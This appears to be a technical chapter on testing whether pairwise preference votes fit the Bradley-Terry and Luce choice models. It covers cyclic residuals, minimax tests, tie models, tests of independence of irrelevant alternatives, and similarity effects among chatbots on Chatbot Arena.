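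A test on all loops is good at detecting small errors that occur everywhere but poor at detecting a single large one. A triangle like the one in the example adds about 5.5 to the statistic. In a dataset with 100 independent loops, the statistic varies by about 14 in either direction by chance, so the effect of one such triangle would be indistinguishable from chance variation. If all 100 loops had the same error, they would add about 550, and the test would almost certainly detect it.

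Neither the deviance nor Pearson's statistic works with one vote per pair. Suppose every pair of 101 language models is compared once, and each model wins exactly 50 of its 100 comparisons. The best-fitting scores are then equal, and every fitted probability is 0.5. The deviance is 2 × 5,050 × ln 2 = 7,001, far above the 5 percent threshold of about 5,115, while Pearson's statistic is 5,050, below the threshold. Both values are the same for any arrangement of wins that gives each model 50. Votes decided by coin flips, which fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, produce almost the same deviance.

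Simulating votes from the fitted model would correct the threshold but would not give the test any power. With one vote per pair, the deviance depends only on how many comparisons each option won, and Bradley-Terry can match those totals exactly. Counting cyclic triads would not help either, because in a complete round of single votes their number also depends only on these totals.

### Separating scores from cycles

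A chi-square test gives a verdict on the whole dataset without showing where the misfit is. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, proposed a method called HodgeRank, which splits the data into a part that scores can explain and a part that they can't. It chooses the scores that minimize

Σ n(i,j) × [L(i,j) − (s(i) − s(j))]², taken over all compared pairs.

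This is ordinary least squares, which is quick to solve even for large datasets. The remainder is the cyclic residual. If every pair has the same number of votes, the example splits as follows.

| Choice | Observed log-odds | Explained by scores | Cyclic residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.847 | 0.565 | 0.282 |
| 2 over 3 | 0.405 | 0.123 | 0.282 |
| 3 over 1 | −0.405 | −0.688 | 0.282 |

The scores explain 77 percent of the sum of squared log-odds, and the cyclic residual accounts for the other 23 percent. A cyclic residual doesn't imply cyclic preferences. Raters in this example prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, and the residual only means that the last preference is weaker than the other two imply. Singh and Davidov note that preferences become intransitive only when the cyclic part is large enough to outweigh the scores.

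The cyclic residual has two parts. One consists of inconsistencies around triangles, and the other, the harmonic part, consists of inconsistencies around longer loops that no triangles fill in. Suppose raters compare answers 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4 and 4 with 1, and each time prefer the first with log-odds of 0.5. The log-odds around the loop sum to 2, but the comparisons form no triangles, so the whole residual is harmonic. If raters also compare 1 with 3, they divide the loop into two triangles, and the sums around those triangles must add up to 2 whatever the log-odds of that comparison.

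Jiang and colleagues use the two parts to judge which comparisons in a ranking to trust. They imagine gourmets who can't agree how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The inconsistencies would then lie mostly in triangles of similar foods, so the ranking would be reliable only for foods that are far apart in it.

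The harmonic part is always zero when every pair has been compared. It can be nonzero on Chatbot Arena, where the votes Ameli and colleagues analyzed cover only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs of models.

The residual also depends on the scale. HodgeRank can use differences in probability, p(i,j) − p(j,i), instead of log-odds. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 then imply 0.8 for the third pair, whereas log-odds imply 0.778. Data that fit Bradley-Terry perfectly would therefore leave a small residual on the probability scale, so only the log-odds version tests Bradley-Terry.

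Jiang and colleagues call the size of the residual a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, but they give no rule for how large it can be by chance. When votes are few, much of the residual can be due to chance. In the example, the squares of the true cyclic residuals add up to 0.24, and with five votes per pair, sampling noise would add about 0.87 on average.

### Testing the cyclic residual

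Singh and Davidov turn this residual into a formal test. Their theory is for numerical comparisons, such as ratings of how much better one answer is than another. Each comparison equals the true difference for that pair plus independent noise, which has the same variance everywhere. The null hypothesis is that every true difference is a difference between two scores. Their main statistic is the HodgeRank residual,

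R = Σ n(i,j) × [average comparison − (ŝ(i) − ŝ(j))]².

If the noise is normal and the null hypothesis is true, R divided by the noise variance follows a chi-square distribution, again with one degree of freedom per independent loop.

Singh and Davidov compared this test with the alternatives by simulating 30 options, with 10 comparisons on each of the 435 pairs. They built in two inconsistent triangles that shared one pair. Each test had a 5 percent chance of rejecting data without inconsistencies.

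| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| Kendall and Babington Smith's count of cyclic triads | 0.078 |
| Count of triads with a significant numerical inconsistency | 0.496 |
| Singh and Davidov's residual test | 0.818 |

Counting cycles detected the problem barely more often than it would have raised a false alarm. Thirty options form 4,060 triads, and if the options are otherwise equally good, about 1,015 of them are cyclic by chance, so two more make no visible difference. The numerical count does better because it accounts for the size of each inconsistency. But it reduces each triad to a yes or no, and about 200 triads would pass its threshold by chance. The residual test uses the sizes of the inconsistencies directly and combines the evidence from all the pairs.

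Someone who already knows which triads to suspect can use a more powerful test still. In another simulation, three triads were mildly inconsistent. A test aimed at exactly those three detected the problem 71 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the residual test. But aiming at the wrong triads lowers power. When the inconsistencies were twice as large, a test aimed at ten other triads detected the problem 34.8 percent of the time, compared with 99.6 percent for the residual test.

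When each pair is compared at most once, the residuals mix noise with inconsistency, and the noise can't be estimated separately from repeated comparisons. The test then needs a prior suspicion about which options are inconsistent. Singh and Davidov name a small group of suspect options in advance, estimate the noise from the other options, and check whether the residuals within the suspect group are larger than that noise would produce.

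They tried this with 30 to 200 options, of which six were suspects involved in four inconsistent triangles. The test detected the problem 42 to 55 percent of the time when a random half of all pairs had one comparison each, and 31 to 43 percent of the time when only a third did. These rates are respectable for such sparse data, but they depend on choosing the right suspects. Choosing them from the same data would invalidate the test, since the largest residuals may be due to chance. Without suspects, the residual test eventually loses its power, even with repeated comparisons, if the number of inconsistent triangles grows more slowly than the number of options.

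Singh and Davidov applied the tests to nine seasons of National Basketball Association results. The main test rejected additive scores in every season, with p-values below 0.0002 in eight seasons and 0.045 in the ninth. They then tested whether the teams involved in cycles in one season were involved again in the next. At the 5 percent level, the rejection rate ranged from 2 to 70 percent, so the inconsistencies were common but hard to predict. Their model has no term for home advantage, and this may explain some of the misfit where two teams played more of their games on one team's court.

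The theory only partly applies to votes. For Bradley-Terry, Singh and Davidov suggest replacing the average comparison with the share of votes, and the difference in scores with the fitted probability. This gives Pearson's statistic without the division by p̂(1 − p̂). They report that it works well in early experiments, but call it "not fully satisfactory" because it ignores the binary nature of votes, and they leave a better test as an open problem.

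The difference between numerical comparisons and votes is greatest with one comparison per pair. If three numerical comparisons sum to 10 around a triangle and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the additive model clearly doesn't fit. But three votes that form a cycle could come from raters with strong cyclic preferences or from raters choosing at random.

### Measuring the distance from Bradley-Terry

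In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) design a test for votes from the start. They ask how far the true choice probabilities must be from Bradley-Terry before any test can reliably detect the difference. Their measure of distance is, up to a constant factor, the root-mean-square difference over all pairs between the true probabilities and those of the closest Bradley-Terry model.

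The test needs at least two votes per pair because it multiplies the errors of separate votes on the same pair. Suppose the fitted model gives option A a 60 percent chance of beating B. A vote for A exceeds the prediction by 0.4, and a vote for B falls short by 0.6. If the true probability is 0.6, the product of two votes' errors averages zero, because positive and negative products cancel. If the true probability is 0.9, it averages 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap. The average product therefore estimates the squared misfit without being inflated by random variation in the votes, whereas the squared error of a single vote is always positive, even when the model is correct.

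Makur and Singh average these products over all the votes on each pair, weight each average by the strength of the pair's two options, and add up the results. They estimate strength from a random walk that tends to move from each option to the ones that beat it. Under Bradley-Terry, the share of time the walk spends at option i is proportional to exp(s(i)).

With n options and k votes on every pair, the smallest detectable distance is of order 1/√(nk). Chance makes the estimate of squared misfit for one pair vary by an amount of order 1/k. Averaging over roughly n² pairs reduces this to 1/(nk), and the square root gives the distance. With 100 options, 1/√(nk) is about 0.07 for two votes per pair and 0.014 for 50. The true limits are these numbers times an unknown constant. Makur and Singh also prove that no test can improve on this order when every pair has been compared.

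Some kinds of misfit don't get easier to find as options are added. Makur and Singh's proof uses a case in which all options are equally good, except that each one has a single opponent against which its chance of winning is 0.5 + η or 0.5 − η. As the number of options n grows, these pairs become a smaller share of all pairs, and the average distance shrinks just as fast as the detection limit, so whether a test can find them depends on η and k but not on n. In simulations with 12 votes per pair and between 32 and 128 options, the number of options made little difference.

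The guarantees also require that no probability is too close to 0 or 1 and that the comparison graph is well connected. A random graph with about n log n compared pairs is enough, so not every pair needs votes.

Because the constant is unknown, the theory doesn't give a threshold for rejection. Makur and Singh offer two ways to get one from the data. The first is to simulate votes from many random Bradley-Terry models, with the same number of votes on each pair as in the real data, and use the 95th percentile of the simulated test statistics as the threshold.

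The second method is a permutation test based on the product rule. A program starts at one option, moves to an option that beat it, and continues this way until it returns to the start. It then reverses the votes it followed. For example, it replaces votes for 2 over 1, 3 over 2 and 1 over 3 with votes for 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1. Under Bradley-Terry both cycles are equally likely, because reversing a cycle leaves each option's total number of wins unchanged and the model gives the same probability to any two sets of votes with the same totals. After many reversals, the program has a new dataset that is as likely as the original if the model is true. Computing the statistic on many such datasets shows how large it gets by chance. In simulated Bradley-Terry data, the two methods gave similar thresholds, although Makur and Singh leave a full theoretical analysis of the permutation test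 to later work.

Makur and Singh tried the test on two sports. For one-day international cricket among eight national teams from 1999 to 2017, the statistic exceeded the threshold for most of the periods tested. They attribute this partly to home advantage, which shows up as a departure from Bradley-Terry because the test treats home and away matches separately. For 15 American football teams from 2001 to 2016, Bradley-Terry fitted well over short periods but failed over long ones, probably because the teams' strengths had changed.

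Both problems have counterparts in preference votes. The answer that appears first may have an advantage like that of a home team, and a chatbot may change while keeping its name. Either could lead a test to reject the Bradley-Terry model, even if the model would fit well under fixed conditions.

In 2025 the same two researchers extended the test to generalized Thurstone models, which keep the additive scores but replace the logistic curve with another that the analyst chooses in advance. When every pair has been compared, the detection limit is again of order 1/√(nk).

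### The shape of the noise

The loop condition jointly tests whether scores are additive and whether a logistic curve turns score differences into probabilities. For another curve, we can replace the log-odds with the inverse of that curve, applied to p. If the noise is normal, for example, Φ⁻¹(p) must sum to zero around each loop, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

In the running example, this sum is 0.524. With 100 votes per pair, z is 2.36, almost the same as the 2.34 from log-odds. No curve can make the model fit these data, because raters choose 1 over 3 less often than 1 over 2, which violates strong stochastic transitivity.

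A misfit in the other direction is harder to interpret. Suppose the first two probabilities are still 0.7 and 0.6, but raters choose 1 over 3 with probability 0.9. The log-odds then sum to −0.94, so a test with enough votes would reject Bradley-Terry. However, a curve that rises more steeply for large score gaps would fit this triangle exactly. Checking whether one curve fits all the data requires more triangles with different gaps.

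The normal and logistic curves are too similar to tell apart in most datasets. Even if we know the first two probabilities exactly, we need about 90,000 votes on the third pair to distinguish the logistic prediction of 0.778 from the normal prediction of 0.782 with 80 percent power. Lopsided pairs require fewer votes. If the first two probabilities are both 0.9, the predictions are 0.988 and 0.995, and about 1,900 votes are enough.

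Careless votes can distort that comparison, however. If raters click at random one time in a hundred, the normal prediction of 0.995 falls to 0.990, close to the logistic one. An apparent difference in the shape of the noise could then be due to misclicks. Ameli and colleagues say analysts typically prefer the logistic curve because its heavier tails fit real data better and because it is easier to compute, but occasional random votes would also produce heavier tails.

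### Ties and misfit on Chatbot Arena

Ameli and colleagues' analysis of Chatbot Arena is one of the few large checks of these models on human votes. They fitted 30 models to the votes and reported each model's losses and errors, but did not formally test fit.

One of their extensions keeps the additive scores but replaces Bradley-Terry's independent, equal-variance noise with noise that can be correlated between chatbots and has a separate variance for each. With ties left out, this lowers the average loss per vote only from 0.6351 to 0.6342. Over about 1.09 million votes, however, that difference gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 2,000. The extension adds at most 516 free parameters, for which the 5 percent threshold is below 600. The test therefore clearly rejects Bradley-Terry, even though it predicts the votes almost as well as the larger model.

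Ameli and colleagues also compared the predicted and observed numbers of wins for each pair of chatbots, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. The typical error was 35 votes for Bradley-Terry and 17 for the extended model. An error of 35 votes is nine percentage points for a pair with 398 votes, the average number, but less than two for a pair with 2,000. Because pairs with more votes get more weight, the typical error is probably closer to two percentage points than to nine. Some of the error is sampling noise, which has a standard deviation of about 10 votes in an evenly matched pair with 398 votes and 22 in one with 2,000.

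Ties give a separate way to test the models. The Davidson and Rao-Kupper models, in which a single parameter ν governs ties, each imply that a simple ratio is the same for every pair:

Davidson: P(tie) / √[P(win) × P(loss)] = ν

Rao-Kupper: P(tie) / [P(win) × P(loss)] = ν² − 1.

Suppose two evenly matched chatbots each win 40 percent of the time and tie 20 percent. Davidson's ratio is 0.5 and Rao-Kupper's is 1.25. With the same ratios, if one chatbot in another pair wins four times as often as the other, Davidson predicts ties in 16.7 percent of votes and Rao-Kupper in 14.6 percent. An analyst can check either prediction by calculating the model's ratio for each pair, without estimating any scores.

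On the Arena votes, the typical error in the number of ties per pair was 104 votes for Rao-Kupper and 110 for Davidson. Adding 20 tie parameters for each chatbot, which let the frequency of ties vary between pairs, reduced the Rao-Kupper error to 17 votes. How often two chatbots tie therefore depends on more than the gap between their scores. This may be because some pairs give nearly identical answers, while others give very different answers that people like about equally well.

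Rao-Kupper's average loss was 0.0005 lower than Davidson's, a difference of nearly 700 in log-likelihood over all the votes. This is overwhelming evidence for Rao-Kupper over Davidson, but Rao-Kupper still fits the ties poorly.

Votes from AI judges raise a further problem when researchers remove inconsistent comparisons before fitting a model. Huang and colleagues mainly propose such a filter, though they ran their four checks of fit on unfiltered verdicts. A judge compares every pair of chatbots on each prompt and several rewordings of it, and the researchers discard the wordings that produce too many cycles.

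Such a filter may make rankings more stable, but it also hides misfit. Suppose chatbot A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, and we collect one vote per pair on each of many prompts. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 2.54, whereas Bradley-Terry requires zero. If we discard every prompt on which the votes form a cycle, the three probabilities fall to 0.567 and the sum falls to 0.80. The filter can also create misfit. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C, and 0.778 for A over C, which fit Bradley-Terry. Discarding the cycles changes them to 0.746, 0.623 and 0.842, and the log-odds around the cycle no longer sum to zero.

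Huang and colleagues also count it as a contradiction when a judge declares A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. Additive scores can easily produce this pattern. If the judge declares a tie whenever two scores differ by less than 0.5, and A, B and C score 0.6, 0.3 and 0, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

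## Independence of irrelevant alternatives and the effect of similar answers

Each score describes a single answer, so the scores cannot show whether two answers are nearly the same, even though similarity can change how people vote. If a near-copy of an answer is added to the options, it may take votes mainly from the original. Raters who compare the two directly may also favour the better one more often than the scores predict. Either pattern contradicts the axiom from which Duncan Luce derived the Bradley-Terry formula in 1959.

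### Luce's axiom and Debreu's objection

Call the set of answers on offer a menu. Luce's axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), requires the odds between two answers to be the same on every menu that contains both:

p(i,E) / p(j,E) = p(i,j) / p(j,i), for every menu E that contains i and j.

If no probability is zero, this is equivalent to giving each answer a score and setting

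p(i,E) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(k)), taken over all answers k in E.

Economists call this the multinomial logit model. With two answers on the menu, it is the Bradley-Terry model.

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu objected to independence of irrelevant alternatives with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. The same problem arises with answers to a prompt. Suppose answers A and A′ are nearly identical, and B takes a different approach. Half of raters like the approach that A and A′ share, half like B's, and nobody has a consistent preference between A and A′.

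| Menu | Share for A | Share for A′ | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | – | 50% |
| A′ and B | – | 50% | 50% |
| A and A′ | 50% | 50% | – |
| All three, under Luce's axiom | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| All three, if A′ takes votes only from A | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Each pair of answers splits the vote evenly, so Luce's axiom implies that each answer gets a third of the votes when all three are offered. B would then lose a third of its supporters when A′ is added, although people who prefer B to A have no reason to switch to a copy of A. More plausibly, A and A′ would split A's original votes evenly. The odds of B over A would then rise from 1 to 2, which violates the axiom.

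These raters are perfectly consistent. Half rank B first and half rank it last, so a mix of rankings explains all their choices. A violation of Luce's axiom is therefore not evidence against the broad class of random utility models.

### What votes on pairs can show

The two cases differ in the last two rows of the table but match in the three rows for pairs. So no number of votes on pairs can show whether the odds change when the menu grows. Testing that requires votes on A against B and votes on a menu that also includes A′.

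In this example, the log-odds of B over A shift by 0.69. A test with about 160 votes on each of the two menus would detect that shift 80 percent of the time. Detecting a shift of 0.10 equally often would take about 7,800 votes per menu. Luce considered a test of this kind in 1959 and calculated that it seemed to need thousands of observations, according to Seshadri and Ugander's *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020).

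Votes on pairs can still refute Luce's axiom indirectly, though they cannot confirm it. For menus of two answers, the axiom gives the Bradley-Terry model, which requires the votes to satisfy the loop condition. Votes that break this condition therefore contradict the axiom.

Similar answers can violate the loop condition in a predictable way, because a single small difference can decide the vote between near-copies. In the earlier example of an answer and its copy with a typo, raters chose the original over the copy 95 percent of the time, while a third answer split the vote almost evenly with both. From the votes comparing each of them with the third answer, Bradley-Terry would predict that the original beats its copy only 52 percent of the time.

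Something similar happens with whole chatbots. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, report that Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of their 7,797 votes without ties. Their results against the same other chatbots imply only 60.3 percent. To measure this effect, the researchers multiply the score gap by a factor k that depends on the pair:

log-odds of i over j = k(i,j) × (s(i) − s(j)).

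The pair's decisiveness, k, is set to 1 for unrelated chatbots. If k is 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55 percent becomes 57 percent, and one of 70 percent becomes 76 percent.

Correlated noise in Thurstone's model might explain a k above 1, because it makes comparisons between similar options less noisy. If all options are equally noisy and unrelated ones have independent noise, then k = 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two similar options' noise. A correlation of 0.47 gives a k of 1.37.

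The nested logit model links this effect to Debreu's. It groups similar options into nests, each with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. For two options in the same nest, k = 1/λ. In Debreu's example, with A and A′ in one nest and all scores equal, B's share of the full menu is 1/(1 + 2^λ). This is one third when λ = 1, as Luce's axiom requires, and approaches one half as λ falls toward zero. With k = 1.37, B's share is 38 percent. But the link comes from the model, so a high k in pairs does not prove that near-copies split votes on larger menus.

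### Dropping an option and estimating again

Economists often have data on only one menu, such as the ways of getting to work in one city. If each option's score is a free parameter, multinomial logit fits the shares on that menu exactly and there is nothing to test. In the classical tests, economists therefore calculate scores from attributes such as cost, using one set of coefficients for everyone. They estimate the coefficients from all the choices, then drop one option and everyone who chose it, and estimate them again. If the model is right, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance.

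Daniel McFadden, William Tye and Kenneth Train proposed this comparison in 1977. Their statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods of the reduced data under the two sets of coefficients. Fry and Harris (1993), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, explain how later researchers tried to improve it.

A coefficient estimate has variance V(all) when it uses the full menu and V(part) when an option is dropped. The chi-square threshold assumes that the difference between the two estimates has variance V(part). McFadden, Tye and Train use the same people for both estimates, so much of the error cancels, the variance is only V(part) − V(all), and their test rejects too rarely. Joel Horowitz estimates the coefficients from separate halves of the data, but this raises the variance to V(part) + V(all), so the test rejects too often.

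Kenneth Small and Cheng Hsiao's compromise is to estimate the full-menu coefficients separately in each half and average them, with a weight of 0.71 on the first half and 0.29 on the second. They then compare this average with the reduced-menu estimate from the second half. The weights give the difference between the two a variance of exactly V(part), as the threshold assumes.

Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, a working paper that appeared in print in 1984, instead use the same people for both estimates and divide by the correct variance:

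T = [b(part) − b(all)]′ [V(part) − V(all)]⁻¹ [b(part) − b(all)].

Here b is the list of coefficients, and V is now their covariance matrix. If the model is true, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution, usually with one degree of freedom for each coefficient that can be estimated from the reduced data.

Suppose 1,000 people choose among three options. Option 1 has an attribute that the other two lack, and the model includes no other attributes. If 500 people choose option 1, 280 choose option 2 and 220 choose option 3, the attribute's estimated coefficient on the full data is ln(500/250) = 0.693. After we drop option 3, the estimate is ln(500/280) = 0.580. The variances are 0.0040 and 0.0056, so T is about 8.2, well above the threshold of 3.84.

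But the people in this example may satisfy Luce's axiom and like option 2 slightly more than option 3 for a reason the model leaves out. Hausman and McFadden warn that a rejection can come from a violation of the axiom, from the wrong choice of attributes, or from both.

They applied the test to 1,408 households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. Dropping the households without a dryer nearly tripled the coefficient on operating cost and gave T = 20.9 on six degrees of freedom, a clear rejection. It also lowered the implied rate at which households discounted future savings from about 120 percent a year to about 40 percent.

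Another approach is to fit a specific alternative model. When Hausman and McFadden put the two kinds of dryer in one nest, they estimated λ at 0.364, and three standard tests of λ = 1 rejected multinomial logit. But when they put gas dryers in a nest with having no dryer, a grouping they considered wrong, two of the tests rejected multinomial logit even more strongly, and the third failed to give a usable result. Rejecting multinomial logit in favour of a nested model therefore does not show that the nest contains the options people find similar.

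Analysts can also test against mixed logit, in which scores vary from person to person. Amengual (2024) describes a test that can detect these unobserved differences without fitting the mixed model.

### When the tests fail

Hausman and McFadden checked their test on a simple case with one attribute and 1,000 choices. It rejected a true model 5.01 percent of the time, almost exactly the intended 5 percent, but later results were less favourable.

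Fry and Harris simulated choices among three options, with shares of about 45, 40 and 15 percent. They ran each test three times, dropping a different option each time. They also simulated choices that violate Luce's axiom by giving options 1 and 2 noise with a correlation of 0.5. For these, they adjusted each test's threshold so that it would reject a true model 5 percent of the time. The table shows the results with 1,000 choices.

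| Test | True model rejected, by option dropped (1, 2, 3) | Similar options detected, after adjustment (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| McFadden, Tye and Train | 0%, 0%, 0% | 18%, 20%, 71% |
| Horowitz | 27%, 26%, 27% | 6%, 6%, 4% |
| Small and Hsiao | 5%, 6%, 6% | 7%, 6%, 6% |
| Hausman and McFadden | 8%, 8%, 9% | 13%, 12%, 0.4% |

Small and Hsiao's test rejected true models about as often as it should, but it detected similar options hardly more often than it wrongly rejected true models. The test by McFadden, Tye and Train did best after the adjustment, but only when the analyst dropped option 3. With the standard threshold, it never rejected a true model in 1,000 simulations, which suggests that the threshold is much too high.

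Fry and Harris attribute part of the Hausman-McFadden test's poor performance to negative values of T, which a chi-square variable cannot take. These occur when the estimated V(part) − V(all) is not a valid variance matrix. Hausman and McFadden also saw negative values, but T was always small and positive after they replaced the matrix with a valid one. *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* (2011) warns that the wrong variance matrix can lead to a wrong conclusion even when T is positive.

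The tests also give conflicting results on real data. Fry and Harris, in *Testing for Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, applied six tests to sentencing in British magistrates' courts. Whether they rejected the axiom depended on which test they used and which version of that test.

*Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model* (Cheng and Long, 2007) reports further simulations in which the rate of false rejections depended on how the attributes were distributed. The results fit an older impression that these tests often reject the axiom when options seem distinct and often fail to reject it when options are close substitutes. Cheng and Long call tests that drop options "unsatisfactory for applied work". Seshadri and Ugander add that, in those simulations, the test often rejected true models even with extraordinarily large samples.

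Some newer tests are more reliable. Amengual finds that simulating data from the fitted model almost eliminates the excess false rejections. *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models* (2019) uses the fact that, under multinomial logit, choices between any two options follow an ordinary two-option logit. One of its tests combines more of these pairs than are needed to estimate the coefficients and checks whether the pairs agree. In simulations, it rejected true models at the right rate and was generally better at detecting false ones.

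All these tests depend on having the right attributes. For answers to a prompt, the attributes would have to come from their text, perhaps through the reward model's network. A failed test could then mean that the network represents the answers poorly rather than that raters violate Luce's axiom. Votes on the same answers in several menus avoid this problem, because each answer can have its own score.

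### How many votes a general test needs

Luce's axiom can fail on any menu, and the number of menus grows quickly with the number of options. Seshadri and Ugander studied how many choices any test would need to detect every possible violation above a given size. This number depends mainly on d, the sum of the sizes of all the menus, and grows at least as fast as √d when many menus overlap.

| Options | d for all pairs | √d | d for all menus | √d |
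|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 5,110 | 71 |
| 20 | 380 | 19 | 10.5 million | 3,238 |
| 30 | 870 | 29 | 16.1 billion | 127,000 |

To convert √d into a number of votes, we would have to multiply it by an unknown constant and divide by δ², where δ is the size of the violation. For all menus, the bound also includes a factor that reduces it slightly, but the number of votes needed still grows exponentially with the number of options, whereas for pairs it grows only in proportion.

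The proof starts with people who choose at random. It links options and menus in a loop, then alternately raises and lowers the choice probabilities around the loop. This leaves each option's total share and each menu's frequency unchanged, so the best-fitting Luce model stays the same. Swapping which probabilities rise and which fall gives two versions of each loop, so 100 separate loops give about 10³⁰ different violations. A general test has to detect all of them, which is impossible with too few observed choices.

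The bound for pairs agrees with the detection limit that Makur and Singh found for their Bradley-Terry test. With k votes on each of the about n²/2 pairs of n options, that limit is of order 1/√(nk). Detecting a violation of size δ therefore takes on the order of n/δ² votes in total, which matches Seshadri and Ugander's minimum.

A likelihood-ratio test against the saturated model can also detect every violation of IIA on the menus in the data, but it needs on the order of d choices rather than √d. Seshadri and Ugander point out that the Hausman-McFadden test checks only whether dropping a particular option changes the estimates, so it does not cover every violation.

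This bound is for the worst case. A researcher who expects a particular kind of violation, such as near-copies with unusually lopsided votes, can test for it with far less data.

### Similar models on Chatbot Arena

Bakshi and colleagues tested that expectation on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes comparing 129 language models, cast from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labelled pairs of models as versions of one model released at different dates (such as two editions of GPT-4), different sizes of model from the same generation, other models from the same lab, or unrelated models.

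After leaving out ties, and then pairs with fewer than 50 remaining votes, they had 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. They jointly estimated the scores and the decisiveness of each kind of pair.

| Relationship | Pairs | Decisiveness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

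Adding these three numbers to Bradley-Terry gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 177.6 on three degrees of freedom, compared with a significance threshold of 7.8. The votes vary more than independent votes should, but the statistic is still 104 after correcting for this.

A simpler check, which doesn't require fitting scores to the whole dataset, compares each pair's direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. Under Bradley-Terry, plotting one against the other should give a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, 1.28 for versions of the same model, 1.23 for sizes of the same model, and 1.10 for other pairs from the same lab.

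Arena data have several weaknesses that could produce a spurious effect. A new model gets many votes just after launch, often against its predecessor, and different pairs of models may receive different prompts. The table shows how decisiveness changed when the researchers adjusted for such problems.

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, ties left out | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
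| Ties kept, using Davidson's model | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties counted as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Separate scores for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| First four weeks of each model dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Same mix of prompts for all kinds of pair | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Doubtful labels dropped | 1.44 | 1.27 | 1.12 |

Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a decisiveness of 0.99, so timing alone does not seem to cause the effect. The treatment of ties matters more, especially for versions. Voters called a tie in 44 percent of votes between versions and 35 percent of votes between unrelated models, but when they did choose between versions, they favoured the better model more consistently than its score predicts.

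Repeating the analysis on 135,634 votes from 2025, covering 53 mostly newer models, gave estimates of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together they differed significantly from 1 (p = 0.004). With the same 50-vote minimum as before, each estimate's interval reached or nearly reached 1.

If similarity causes the effect, the texts of the answers should predict it. In the 2025 data, pairs whose answers used more similar words had more decisive votes, and adding the family labels to this measure hardly improved the fit. In a smaller set of 2024 votes, similar formatting predicted decisiveness best, but the labels still added information. In both datasets, similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor than similarity of wording.

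### A small correction

Bakshi and colleagues then used these relationships to predict votes. Their correction adds six parameters to Bradley-Terry with ties, one for decisiveness and one for the frequency of ties in each kind of related pair. On a held-out random fifth of the 2024 votes, it lowered the average loss by 0.00096 from about 1.05, or roughly 0.1 percent. The tie parameters alone accounted for 0.00091 of this.

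The decisiveness parameters mostly affect the odds between related models. Without them, the predicted log-odds for held-out votes between related models were about 9 percent too close to even, and adding them reduced this error to about 4 percent. The leaderboard order barely changed, because about 89 percent of votes are between unrelated models. No model moved by more than 8 Elo points.

It is less clear that a correction learned from old models helps with new ones. When the researchers applied the 2024 correction to the 2025 votes without re-estimating it, the average loss for non-tied votes between relatives fell by 0.00014. The 95 percent interval ran from an increase of 0.0029 to a decrease of 0.0017. The correction also tended to overshoot, making the predicted odds too lopsided.

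A lab that wants to know whether its new model beats the old one can instead collect votes between the two. In simulations from the fitted model, about 260 of these direct votes estimated the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimating it from votes against other opponents, using ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, left an error of about 2.5 points regardless of the number of votes.

### Similar answers or shared strengths?

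Related models may do well and badly on the same prompts. Pooling votes across prompts can then make the votes between these models look more decisive than a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled data predicts, even if Bradley-Terry holds exactly for each prompt.

Suppose an old and a new version of a model compete with an unrelated model whose score is always 0. On half the prompts, the new version scores 2.5 and the old one 1.5. On the other half, they score −1.5 and −2.5. The new version is always one point ahead, so it beats the old one 73 percent of the time. Against the unrelated model, the new version wins 92 percent of votes on the first half and 18 percent on the second, for an average of 55 percent. The old version averages 45 percent. A Bradley-Terry model based on these two averages would predict that the new version beats the old one only 60 percent of the time.

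Differences between voters can have the same effect. If some voters like a style that both versions share and others dislike it, votes between either version and an unrelated model move toward an even split, while votes between the two versions do not.

Bakshi and colleagues grouped prompts into 20 topics and allowed each model's score to vary by topic. The effect remained, and in the 2025 data decisiveness rose to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24. But prompts within a topic still differ, and Arena has only one vote on each pair of answers, so the data cannot separate the effect of similarity within a single comparison from that of model strengths that vary by prompt or voter.

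### Menus of three answers

To test Debreu's prediction directly, Bakshi and colleagues collected answers from eight language models to 200 Arena prompts. Four other language models acted as judges and chose the best of two or three answers, making 138,400 judgments in all. The researchers balanced the order of the answers.

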